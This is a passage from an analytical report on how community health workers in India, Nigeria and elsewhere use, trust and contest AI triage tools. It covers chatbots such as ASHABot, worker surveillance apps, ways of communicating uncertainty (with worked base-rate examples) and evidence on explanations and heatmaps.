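Workers who don't know how a tool fails may never doubt its outputs. ASHABot accidentally taught some workers about one of its failures. When it couldn't answer a voice message, it displayed its transcription of the question, and ASHAs saw that the transcription was sometimes wrong. A few stopped using voice for critical questions, and one asked her ANM which vaccine to give in case the bot misunderstood. The researchers worried that the transcriptions lowered confidence in the bot, but the ASHAs' caution seems justified. However, the bot showed the transcription only when it had no answer. It once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law". It recognized the likely error in that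 case, but a more plausible mistake could produce a fluent answer to the wrong question, and the worker wouldn't see the transcription.

**Rank.** For *Power, surveillance, and the limits of resistance*, Dhaliwal (2026) followed 28 ASHAs (community health workers) in northern India through their working days in 2023. When one of them, Leela, returned to the clinic exhausted after registering families for health insurance, an auxiliary nurse midwife told her to wash everyone's teacups and go home, and she did. Dhaliwal argues that rank, insecure pay and routine surveillance together leave ASHAs little room to refuse anything. The research was not about AI, but a worker who can't refuse an order like this is badly placed to overrule her supervisor's software.

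CHWs can also see the tool as a higher authority than their supervisor. ASHABot's welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA said she trusted the bot because "whatever the government says is correct". Wadhwa and colleagues note that CHWs often judge advice by the social standing of its source as much as by its technical origin. A programme could remove the ministry's name from the screen, but that wouldn't give an ASHA the authority to refer a child.

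Some workers do challenge people who outrank them. An ASHA in the same study saw an ANM give a deworming drug to a woman who was three months pregnant, though it is usually given in the sixth month. The ANM brushed off her objection, so the ASHA reported the incident to the doctor at a monthly meeting. She knew the rule and had regular access to someone senior to the ANM.

Fear of being scolded can keep community health workers from questioning an output they doubt, because the obvious person to ask is their supervisor. ASHAs in the ASHABot study said supervisors had scolded them for not knowing basic things, and they liked the bot partly because they could ask it questions without being judged. Their fear was reasonable: one supervisor, an ANM, complained to the researchers about the "silly questions" that experienced ASHAs asked. An output that included the instruction "call your ANM about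 this child" would give the worker a reason to call that doesn't expose her ignorance, though it wouldn't change how the ANM treats her.

Fear of blame can also make people avoid a tool. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 22 professionals were reluctant to rely on AI when legal responsibility was unclear. Unlike a doctor who worries about being blamed for following the AI, an ASHA may have more to fear from ignoring it.

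Correcting an output takes time. One of the ASHAs who didn't want to enter corrections told Okolo and colleagues that typing them would add to her workload, and that she also had housework to do. The workload has probably grown since. A union leader quoted in Data & Society's *From Care Labor to Data Labor* says that ASHAs in the state of Haryana have "as many apps as there are diseases". New Lines Magazine's *India's digital health push is overworking its front-line women* describes workers updating records late into the night, often on phones and data plans they pay for themselves.

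Lack of time can also keep workers from using a tool at all. In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) report that 19 of the 20 ASHAs in their study had heard of ASHA Saheli, apparently the same chatbot as ASHABot under its WhatsApp name, but none had used it in the past month. The ASHAs talked about workload and the cost of mobile data. A one-tap objection button would suit these workers better than the written explanation that the Kano trial required, but they would still need a spare minute to count a baby's breaths again.

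An ASHA's advice is useful only if the family follows it, and families are easier to persuade when a chatbot gives the same advice. One ASHA in Rajasthan showed two women a chatbot's answer that a contraceptive injection doesn't cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning. Two of the ASHAs interviewed by Sehgal and colleagues wanted to play a training chatbot's audio to resistant relatives. The researchers advise against this. They regard a woman's informed refusal of contraception as a legitimate result, so they don't count persuading a family as a success in itself.

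A worker who has used the tool to back up her advice finds it harder to contradict the tool later. An ASHA told Okolo and colleagues that families would think she was "telling different things at different times". If the app went wrong during a visit, she planned to say she suddenly felt ill and would come back later. Most of the other workers were less worried, and 19 of the 21 thought families would trust them over the app. Letting the worker see the result privately and choose what to show the family might still help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

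### Apps that watch the worker

In May 2021, managers in Haryana told ASHAs to install an app called Shield 360 on their new work phones. Coda Story reports that the app tracked their location in real time, monitored their use of other apps and let officials delete things remotely. About 11,000 ASHAs had it installed, many without knowing what it did. Managers told ASHAs who objected that they would have to return the phones, which they needed for work.

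Other programmes have introduced similar tools. BehanBox reports that ASHAs in the city of Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar had to upload a photograph to an attendance app three times a day, so women who used to go home in the afternoon had to stay until five or later. ASHAs in Telangana have protested against GPS tracking, and a union leader quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *ASHA workers protest GPS tracking, low wages* complained of being monitored "as if we are not to be trusted". Other health workers have also objected. The Tribune's *Haryana health employees oppose geo-fencing attendance app over privacy concerns* describes opposition after the state extended a location-based attendance app to all doctors and health workers.

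These apps don't give medical advice, and there seems to be no study of whether monitored workers override advice less often, but it is plausible that they do. A worker who has learnt that her phone is used to monitor her will probably assume that a triage app is too, and that an override will look like disobedience. Some ASHABot users avoided sensitive questions because they suspected that someone was watching. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that the question would be traced back to her. These users were partly right, because the researchers and the non-profit running the project did read the questions, though the researchers did not share chats with supervisors.

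Nobody can consider a health worker's objection without some record of it, and she fears that record. Hiding her name would help, but then nobody could reply to her or follow up on the patient. The programme has to decide who may see overrides and whether they can affect her pay. She also has to believe that the programme will keep to those rules, and better wording on the screen won't convince her.

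The fear may also cause interviews to overstate how much workers defer to these tools. Several ASHAs appeared to see the study by Sehgal and colleagues as a government performance check, and someone who thinks that is unlikely to admit she ignores official tools.

Some ASHAs told Okolo and colleagues that the government should have the app's data because it would finally show how hard they work. They might have felt differently about sharing a log of their mistakes.

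On 25 June 2021, more than 15,000 ASHAs held a sit-down protest in 22 districts, which led managers to pause installations of Shield 360. ASHAs also act collectively over pay. Kurup (2026), in *Karnataka ASHA workers' long fight for raise and recognition*, reports that ASHAs in Karnataka called off a 13-day protest at the end of November 2026, after around 20 protests over pay, sick leave and retirement benefits.

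### Workers who do not go along

Deference is far from universal. In the Kano trial, CHEWs ignored about two-thirds of the LLM's recommendations, but nobody acted on their plans and disagreeing had no downside for them. This fits the idea that workers defer more when disagreeing has a downside, although Kano differed from rural India in many other ways.

Experienced ASHAs may also be right that they would catch some errors. Fifteen of the 21 in Uttar Pradesh said they would. This is most believable when they can check the signs themselves, as with pneumonia, where they already count breaths and look for a sinking chest. But their confidence deserves some doubt, because only one of them considered that she might miss a wrong diagnosis, and the Kano CHEWs, who had more training, could barely tell good advice from bad.

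Vota argues that CHWs who distrust AI understand it perfectly well. They have watched digital projects arrive and disappear, they do much of the extra data entry for little or no pay, and the tools often serve managers more than workers. Vota also notes that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. These are good reasons to distrust a programme, but they don't help a worker decide whether an answer about a particular child is wrong, because a tool used to monitor workers may still identify pneumonia correctly.

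Providers who work for themselves can act on their reservations more easily. Kumar, Rayal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Providers’ Attitude Toward AI in India’s Informal Health Care Sector*, surveyed 406 providers in Gujarat and Jharkhand in 2022, some with no formal medical training and others who practised traditional systems such as Ayurveda. Most people with tuberculosis in India see these providers first. Of the 288 in the final analysis, 94% believed AI could improve the accuracy of tuberculosis diagnosis, but only 69% were willing to try software that reads X-rays.

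In Gujarat, providers who trusted their local radiologists more were much less willing to try the software, perhaps because they saw no need for it. In poorer Jharkhand, those with more trust were more willing, though that could be chance. The Gujarat result is shaky too, because nearly everyone there rated radiologists close to the maximum, leaving little variation to analyse. The researchers also dropped 92 people with incomplete answers, many of whom had no access to a radiologist and so might have had the most use for the software.

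The survey measured willingness to try a tool, which is different from willingness to contradict it. Still, nearly a third of these providers could turn down a technology that almost all of them believed in, a choice an ASHA doesn't have when her manager installs an app on her work phone.

### Acceptance or critical use?

Vota wants programmes to stop treating trust as the goal and to aim for workers who can spot a bad recommendation and feel able to override it. An earlier column, *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025), recommends teaching CHWs how AI fails before teaching them which buttons to press. Both are commentary. The first principle in Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) is similarly that technology should strengthen workers' agency and confidence, but it is based on the organisation's experience, not a trial. *AI in Global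 Health* (Ismail and Kumar, 2021) also calls for tools that preserve workers' judgement, and has stronger evidence from three years of fieldwork with women health workers and their communities. None of these sources shows that more critical workers give better care.

Acceptance is a poor target because programme staff who track only usage can't tell a worker who follows every output from one who uses the tool well.

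Critical use is a better aim, but it has to mean more than general scepticism, which can lead workers to reject good advice as well as bad. Some ASHAs checked ASHABot less after weeks of good answers, which was reasonable because checking every answer would have taken hours they didn't have. They needed to know which answers to check, such as answers to spoken questions that the bot might have transcribed wrongly, or answers about a child with a danger sign that nobody had typed in.

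If a programme trains ASHAs to question outputs but they are still scolded, tracked and insecurely paid, it makes them responsible for catching errors without protecting them when they speak up. Keeping quiet may then be sensible, and training them to doubt more would mostly add to the doubts they don't voice.

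## How should the tool say how sure it is?

A tool can help workers choose which outputs to check by showing how sure it is. But "70% sure" alone is little use to a community health worker on a home visit, because she has to decide whether to measure again, phone a nurse or set off for the health centre, and the best choice depends on why the tool is unsure.

### Reasons for doubt

Sometimes the tool has every fact it asks for, and its training data included thousands of similar children, but the facts still don't settle the question. On the first day of a fever, a child with early pneumonia can look much like a child with a cold. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) defines as irreducible variability in the data. The worker needs new information, such as from a malaria test or a second visit the next day, or must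 act on the probabilities. Better software may not help much. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, argue that improved models are unlikely to resolve conflicts already present in the medical evidence.

In other cases, the child is unlike the children in the training data. An app trained on records of one- to five-year-olds may still give a definite answer for a newborn. The worker should then disregard the answer and use the printed protocol or ask someone.

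The input can also be missing or poor. For example, nobody may have entered whether the child is drinking, the X-ray may be blurred, or the software may have misheard a spoken question, as ASHABot did with the "slow mother-in-law". This is the easiest problem to fix, because the worker can often do it on the spot.

| Why the tool is unsure | What the worker should do | What the screen could show |
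|---|---|---|
| The facts don't settle it | Get a new fact, or act on the odds | How many children with this result are severely ill |
| The child is unlike the training cases | Follow the printed protocol or call someone | "This app is not for babies under 2 months" |
| Input is missing or poor | Ask, measure or photograph again | "Nobody has entered whether the child is drinking" |

A single confidence figure hides these differences. One common way to produce such a figure is an ensemble, several copies of a model that developers train separately and then run on the same case. If *p* is the probability that one copy gives and *m* is the average across copies, the total uncertainty about a yes/no outcome splits into two parts:

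*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The average on the right measures the doubt within each copy, and the variance measures how far the copies disagree. Suppose four copies all give a child a 50% chance of severe illness. The total is 0.25, and none of it comes from disagreement. For a second child, two copies give 10% and two give 90%. The average chance and the total are the same as before, but now 0.16 of the total comes from disagreement, which suggests that the case is unfamiliar. A screen that shows only "50%" would look the same for both children.

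The split between the copies is only a hint, though. Copies trained on the same records can all agree on a wrong answer, and no formula can detect a danger sign that the app never asks about.

### A thousand feverish children

Suppose an app assesses 1,000 children with fever, 40 of whom are severely ill. It has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Severely ill | Not severely ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
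| App flags the child | 36 | 288 | 324 |
| App clears the child | 4 | 672 | 676 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 324 children the app flags, 36 are severely ill, or 1 in 9. Of the 676 it clears, 4 are severely ill, or 1 in 169.

If the screen shows "Positive", many workers and most parents will think the child has a severe illness, which is wrong for eight out of nine flagged children. "Negative" is correct much more often, but four families would still go home reassured with a severely ill child.

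Calling the app "90% accurate" is even more misleading. The 90% is the share of severely ill children whom the app flags. A worker looking at a flagged child needs to know the share of flagged children who are severely ill, which is 11%. Overall, the app is right about 708 children (36 + 672), or 71%, not 90%. An app that cleared every child would be right 96% of the time but miss all 40 who needed care.

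Doctors confuse these figures too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive stool test. The right answer was about 5%, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians got the same information as counts of people (natural frequencies), 16 found the right answer. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, and 87% could after training in natural frequencies.

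Odds give the same results as the table and show where the worker's own observations fit. Before the worker opens the app, the odds that a child is severely ill are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. A flag is three times as common among severely ill children as among the others (90% against 30%), so it triples the odds to 1 to 8, which is 1 child in 9. A clear result is one-seventh as common among severely ill children (10% against 70%), so it lowers the odds to 1 to 168.

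Now suppose the worker sees that a child whom the app has cleared is limp and won't drink. If these signs are 20 times as common among severely ill children as among other children (an invented figure), and they add information that the app's questions didn't cover, the odds that the child is severely ill rise from 1:168 to 20:168. That is about 1 child in 9, the same as for a flagged child. So if a flag is enough reason to refer a child, these signs are enough reason to refer a child the app has cleared.

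The figures also depend on where she works. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 feverish children are severely ill, a flag from the same app would mean a 43% chance of severe illness, and 1 in 29 cleared children would be severely ill. A message written for village visits would badly understate the danger at the clinic.

### Percentages, counts, words, colours and lists

No experiment seems to have compared ways of showing a probability to health workers in low-income countries. The best evidence comes from studies of patients and the general public. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of that evidence and draws on 161 articles published up to 2020. Here is how each format might present the results from the example.

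| Format | Flagged child | Cleared child |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 11% | 0.6% |
| Count out of 100 | 11 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 9 | 1 in 169 |
| Words | "Unlikely to be severely ill" | "Very unlikely to be severely ill" |
| Colour | Yellow or red | Green |
| Short list | "Pneumonia, malaria or a virus" | "A virus or mild malaria" |

The experiments with physicians seem to favour counts over percentages, but the physicians had to work out the chance of disease from the test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which is a harder task than a CHW would have. An app can do that calculation and show only the answer, so much of the advantage of counts may disappear. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk seems equally large as a percentage and as a count out of 100. Their companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability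 Format, Part 1* (2025), found conflicting results on whether people remember percentages or counts better.

The choice between percentages and counts may depend on the reader's schooling. In the pilot trial *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, less-educated readers knew fewer of the exact figures than better-educated readers when the figures were percentages, but not when they were natural frequencies (counts). Both groups understood the gist equally well. The difference in exact knowledge is a modest reason to prefer counts for ASHAs.

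A risk seems larger when written as "1 in 9" than as "11 in 100", although "1 in 9" is shorter and easy to picture. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong, and they found moderate evidence that the "1 in 9" format also makes people more willing to act. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* likewise found that risks seemed highest as "1 in x" and lowest as percentages. Some exaggeration might help if workers refer too few children, but it is a poor way to inform a worker who is supposed to weigh the output against her own judgement. The format also makes risks harder to compare. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) describes a common tendency to focus on the first number and ignore the second, which would make 1 in 9 and 1 in 169 look alike. Always using 100 as the second number avoids this.

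Workers with little schooling can probably understand chances well enough if the tool presents them concretely. *Probabilistic cognition in two indigenous Mayan groups* found that Guatemalan adults with no formal education did as well as Mayan schoolchildren and Western adults on tasks involving proportions and new information. *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* (Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues, 2021) found that children who counted icons, without using probabilities or written numbers, could solve the kind of problem that the physicians could not.

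An app could therefore show 100 small figures of people with 11 coloured in. It should show all 100, because Ancker and colleagues found that people overestimate a risk when they see only the affected figures. Seeing the unaffected figures too makes a risk seem somewhat smaller than the number alone does. Programmes should test any such picture on the workers who will use it. *We Are Tired of Explaining* cites a study in which ASHAs widely misread even simple graphics meant to explain an AI's output.

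On the evidence, words alone are the weakest way to say how sure the tool is. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials and found that terms such as "common" led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people, who understood numbers, or words with numbers, as intended more often than words alone. Translating the words would add another source of error. In the worked example, it is also accurate to say that a flagged child is "unlikely" to be severely ill, but a worker who reads that may well stay at home.

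Colour is the only format here with a track record among frontline health workers in low-income settings. The CRADLE device, a cheap blood pressure monitor for pregnant women, shows a green, yellow or red light next to the reading. *Implementing a community-level intervention to control hypertensive disorders in pregnancy* describes the rules for village health workers: yellow means refer the woman within 24 hours, and red means move her at once. *The CRADLE vital signs alert* (Nathan, Boene and colleagues, 2018) reports that CHEWs and nurses in Nigeria and hospital staff in South Africa all liked the lights, which made them more confident in their decisions. The ASHAs in that study used an earlier version without lights, so the study can't show how ASHAs would use colours.

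The device's popularity doesn't show that it improves care. Vousden, Lawley and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a novel vital sign device on maternal mortality and morbidity*, introduced it across ten areas in eight countries, in a trial that covered 536,223 deliveries. The combined rate of death, eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure) and emergency hysterectomy fell from 79.4 to 72.8 per 10,000 deliveries. But rates varied so much between places and over time that, after adjustment, the trial couldn't show whether the device had helped or harmed. The trial also combined the lights with new equipment and training, so even a clear benefit would not have shown whether the colours helped.

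The CRADLE lights have two features worth copying. Each colour comes with an action, and the reading stays on the screen, so a worker can see that a systolic pressure of 139 is only just green. On an AI tool, a colour without a number would give her nothing to contest. It could also confuse her, since red might mean that the child is very ill or that the app is very sure. Using colour only for urgency is safer.

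A short list of possible conditions can keep a worker from fixing on one diagnosis too early. Developers can set the length of the list so that it includes the right condition in, say, 95% of cases, and a longer list then signals more doubt. But the 95% is an average over cases like those the developers used, so the list could miss the right condition much more often for newborns. A list is most useful when it leads to a decision. If it contains severe malaria, pneumonia and sepsis, the worker doesn't have to choose among them, because all three need referral. But a list of one dangerous condition and two harmless ones doesn't help her decide unless the app also recommends what to do.

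A message for a flagged child could combine these points:

> Refer this child to the health centre today.  
> Out of 100 children with this result, about 11 are severely ill and 89 are not. The app cannot tell which group this child is in.  
> The app used age, temperature and cough. Nobody has entered whether the child is drinking. Check this now.  
> If the child is limp or cannot drink, leave for the health centre at once.

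And for a child the app clears:

> The app found no reason to refer. Fewer than 1 in 100 children with this result are severely ill, but the app does miss some. Nobody has entered whether the child is drinking. Check this now. If the child is limp or cannot drink, refer at once, even though the app found no reason to.

The flagged message starts with the action because "11 in 100" may look too small to justify a long trip. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients often saw a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. Whether 11% is high enough to refer depends on how many unneeded trips are worth making to find one sick child (eight, in this example). The programme should decide this rather than leave it to a worker on a doorstep. Both messages are drafts that a programme would need to test in the local language.

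### When a score is not a probability

All of this assumes that the app has a trustworthy number to show. A calibrated probability is a stated chance that matches how often the event happens. If an app gives 200 children a 10% chance of severe illness, about 20 of them should turn out to be severely ill. In symbols, for every value *p* that the app can show,

P(severely ill | app shows *p*) = *p*.

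Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. In the village example, an app that showed "4%" for every child would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the worker tell which children are at higher risk.

Many scores aren't calibrated, and some were never meant to be probabilities. A computer-aided detection (CAD) score of 60 out of 100, for instance, doesn't mean a 60% chance of tuberculosis. A score can also be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose developers test the fever app on hospital records in which half the children are severely ill. Of 1,000 children, it flags 450 of the 500 who are severely ill and 150 of the 500 who aren't, so the developers could accurately label a flag "75% chance of severe illness". In the village, where 4% of children are severely ill, a flagged child has only an 11% chance of severe illness, even though the app's sensitivity and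 specificity haven't changed.

The remedy is to count what happens to local children, but this is hard to do. If a programme followed up all 324 flagged children and found 36 severely ill, it could be fairly confident that the true share was between 8% and 15%. For the cleared children, it would have to trace 676 families to find four cases, and the true share could still be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%. A figure that is right on average can also be far too low for some group of children.

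LLMs add another difficulty, because their "confidence" can mean several things. Developers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, as Warren and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiment using the probabilities for "True" and "False". Users can also ask the model for a confidence score, which it generates as text like the rest of its output. Neither figure necessarily matches how often the model is right about patients.

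*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that LLMs are consistent but miscalibrated when they put risks into words. Consistency can mislead a worker who tests an answer by asking again, since she may get the same wrong figure every time.

The paper also distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. "Faithful uncertainty" means that a model's wording matches its internal confidence. "Linguistic calibration" means that readers can use the wording to make calibrated predictions. A model that is internally certain of a wrong answer, and sounds certain, is still faithful. Only linguistic calibration is much use to community health workers, and testing it requires those workers as well as the model.

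Such a test has to use the language CHWs use and the kinds of questions they ask. The models in the Rwandan study did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. If a model's stated confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy, workers who use Kinyarwanda will get more overconfident answers than those who use English. When workers speak their questions, the software may also transcribe one wrongly, and the model may then be rightly confident in its answer to a question the worker didn't ask.

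A programme could test whether the tool's stated confidence is reliable by having clinicians grade a few hundred real answers and comparing the error rates at each confidence level. If answers labelled "high confidence" are wrong about as often as the rest, the label is useless and the programme should remove it. Even a model that is right 92% of the time doesn't help workers find the wrong 8% if it expresses the same confidence in every answer.

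### How lopsided training data affects users

Training a tool on data with too many cases of one disease can distort its users' judgement as well as its scores. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain, most without much medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. For each case, they saw ten vague symptoms, gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. They judged 60 cases with each of two tools.

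The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, as might happen with records from an outbreak. The unbalanced tool was right for 95% of its own training cases, but answering "dengue" every time would have scored about 90%. On new cases with an even mix of diseases, it scored 73%, against 82% for the balanced tool. For the experiment, the researchers picked cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time, so any difference in how people used the tools came from the pattern of the errors.

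| Average share of cases | Balanced tool | Lopsided tool |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: participant switched | 55% | 12% |
| First answer right, advice wrong: participant switched | 42% | 25% |
| Difference (discernment) | 13 points | −13 points |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided tool's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. That is probably part of the explanation, but participants still followed its wrong advice more often than its right advice, so being more sceptical did not make them better at telling the two apart.

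The experiment also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. The instructions described the cold as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Yet the researchers' statistical model implies that participants with the balanced tool answered "dengue" about 63 times for every 100 "cold" answers, even before seeing the advice on a case. After the advice, the figure fell to about 50. With the lopsided tool, it rose from about 70 before the advice to about 110 after it.

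The researchers think the early answers largely took dengue's rarity into account, which seems generous given the six cases. But dengue was far more common in the exercise than it is in Europe, so participants may have had good reason to doubt the stated rates, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The most worrying result for contesting is that, as people worked through the lopsided tool's cases, they answered "dengue" more and more often before seeing its advice on the case. If the same happens to a CHW over months of use, she will gradually lose the independent judgement she needs to catch the tool's errors. One online session with 46 lay people can't show that this happens to CHWs. Still, asking the worker for her own view first may protect her less than it appears to, because earlier outputs may already have shaped that view.

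### The case against showing uncertainty

Some designers would rather show only a plain instruction, because a CHW with a crying child and an anxious family has little attention to spare, and extra numbers can distract her from the one thing she has to do. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* warns that too many numbers can overwhelm readers and reduce their understanding. The first of the two reviews by Ancker and colleagues found that people remember a percentage less well with each extra decimal place, and the second found weak evidence that they also trust it less. These are good reasons to show one round number below a clear instruction, without ranges or decimals, but they don't justify leaving out the number altogether.

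A second worry is that workers will stop trusting a tool that shows uncertainty. Ancker and colleagues found only five results on whether showing uncertainty affects trust in health information, too few for a conclusion. Some loss of trust would be welcome if workers became more sceptical of wrong outputs, and research outside health care suggests that this can happen. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which stating a model's uncertainty helped people spot unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* cites work in which a frequency format helped users adjust their reliance and made them less likely to favour what they already believed. But a certainty score can't replace the evidence behind an output. The 208 people in Warren and colleagues' own experiment rated that evidence as the most useful information, however certain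 the AI was.

Deciding what to tell families is harder. Nathan and colleagues found that the CRADLE lights encouraged women to accept treatment and referral. A screen that reads "89 are not severely ill" could have the opposite effect on a grandmother who doesn't want to pay for the trip. The worker could see the number privately and show the family only the instruction, but then she would be withholding information they might reasonably want. It may be better to let her explain the number in her own words, such as "most children like this get better, but some die without treatment, and I can't tell which yours is."

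The last objection is that workers who see any risk will refer everyone. In the worked example, that would mean 676 extra trips to find the four children whom the app missed. That is 169 trips per missed child, compared with nine per severely ill child among those the app flagged. The extra patients could also delay care for the children who need it most. The danger is plausible, because *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that professionals tend to overestimate the chance of disease after negative results as well as positive ones. A worker who fears blame has even more reason to refer.

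However, people don't always act differently when a risk seems larger. Ancker and colleagues found much stronger evidence that the format of a risk affects how large it seems than that it affects behaviour. They found only one usable comparison of whether showing uncertainty changed what people intended to do, and it showed no difference. Stating the risk could also lead workers to refer too few children, if 11 in 100 seems low to them. A programme could test this by randomly assigning workers to receive the instruction with or without the number. It would have to count both the unneeded trips and the severely ill children who stayed at home, because a count of referrals alone could make either message look better.

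## Do explanations, heatmaps and enforced pauses help workers catch errors?

A worker who doubts an output still has to find out whether she is right. Designers have tried to help by explaining why the tool gave its answer and by making the worker stop and think before she accepts it. Both have had mixed results, and most of the experiments that measured how many errors people caught used online volunteers or doctors.

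### Reasons that persuade and reasons a worker can check

Suppose an app advises referral for a feverish two-year-old and gives the reason "62 breaths a minute". The worker can check this by watching the child's chest and counting breaths for a minute. If she counts 26, she has found an error, even if she knows nothing about AI.

Some tuberculosis software explains its answer with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced that answer. The operator would have to read the X-ray to judge whether the coloured patch of lung is diseased, and programmes buy the software because she can't. The heatmap may make the answer more convincing without making it any easier to check.

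*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it understandable, whether it helps them do their task, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A clear and persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and a community health worker has no way to test for this. She can check whether the stated facts are true of the child and whether her printed protocol draws the same conclusion from them.

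According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and explanations don't consistently reduce this deference.

### What CHWs saw in the heatmaps

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed AI explanations to 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh. All were women, with an average of 14 years of experience, and 28 had at most a high-school education. Most had never heard of AI.

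Each CHW used a mock app on a tablet to photograph a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app ran no AI and displayed a preset diagnosis, such as moderate or severe jaundice, followed by two pictures that supposedly explained it. The pictures were simplified versions of those produced by LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating which parts of an input influenced a model. One picture shaded the influential parts of the body yellow and the rest grey. The other showed three copies of the photo, one for each level of severity, arranged in order of the model's confidence and marked with coloured boxes.

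| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some CHWs read it |
|---|---|---|
| A bar shading from yellow to grey | Yellow areas influenced the answer more | The baby has jaundice "in three parts" out of four |
| A grey face | The face had little influence | The baby has darker skin |
| Three copies of the photo | The case for each level of severity | One baby getting sicker, or several babies |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the app was | A body temperature |
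| Copies of different sizes | Larger means more confident | Children of different ages |

Only one of the 35 could use the colour bar effectively. The pictures also interfered with what the women already knew. All of them understood that jaundice affects the whole body when they talked about it on its own, but with the pictures in front of them, they said that some parts of the baby had more jaundice than others. When an explanation contradicted their intuition, they tended to doubt themselves rather than the app.

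The researchers kept redesigning the pictures during the study. Switching to shades of pink, which has weaker associations than red or green, didn't lead any of the women to read them correctly. Removing colour and labelling the outlined body parts in words helped a few, but they had to be told to read the labels. Almost all the women read the diagnosis at the top of the screen unprompted and skipped the other text, so a reason probably has to sit right beside the diagnosis to be noticed.

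The CHWs wanted the app to name the symptoms behind its answer. The pictures nearly did this already. For severe jaundice, they highlighted the hands and feet, because yellow palms and soles are a sign of severe disease. The sentence "The palms and soles look yellow" gives the same information in words, and the worker can check it by looking.

That check is still rough. The researchers based their pictures on Kramer's rule, which links the spread of yellowness to the level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes it. The bilirubin ranges for the rule's five stages overlap so much that a level of 200 micromoles per litre fits three of them. A worker who disagrees with the app about whether a baby's feet are yellow therefore has a good reason to ask for a blood test, but she hasn't proved the app wrong.

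Despite their confusion, the CHWs strongly wanted explanations, both to learn from and to help convince families. Most already trusted the app, and the explanations made them trust it more. One woman misunderstood the app in a way that was arguably helpful. The Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", and she concluded that the app was uncertain and that a doctor would make the real diagnosis.

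The study didn't test the CHWs on wrong diagnoses, so it can't show how many errors any of these designs would help them catch.

### Explanations in experiments that counted errors

Warren and colleagues counted errors in an experiment with 208 English-speaking online participants. Each participant saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or choose to "do more research". One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

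| Explanation shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. But discernment was high in all three, compared with 3.8 points for the CHEWs in Kano. One likely reason is that everyone could open two short source documents on the same screen and check the verdict against them. We can't confirm this from the experiment, because every group had the documents. People also expect fewer errors from a tool that is right nine times out of ten, so they might check it less.

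About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people followed them at most 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time in a study on health questions. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking, since 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

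Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easy. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar, both with AI suggestions. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, people can often check an explanation directly, for instance by adding up the lengths along a path. Okolo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people relied less on wrong advice when its explanation took less effort to verify.

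An explanation that people can't verify may do harm. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to LLMs, cites a study in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were.

### An alert with reasons the worker can check

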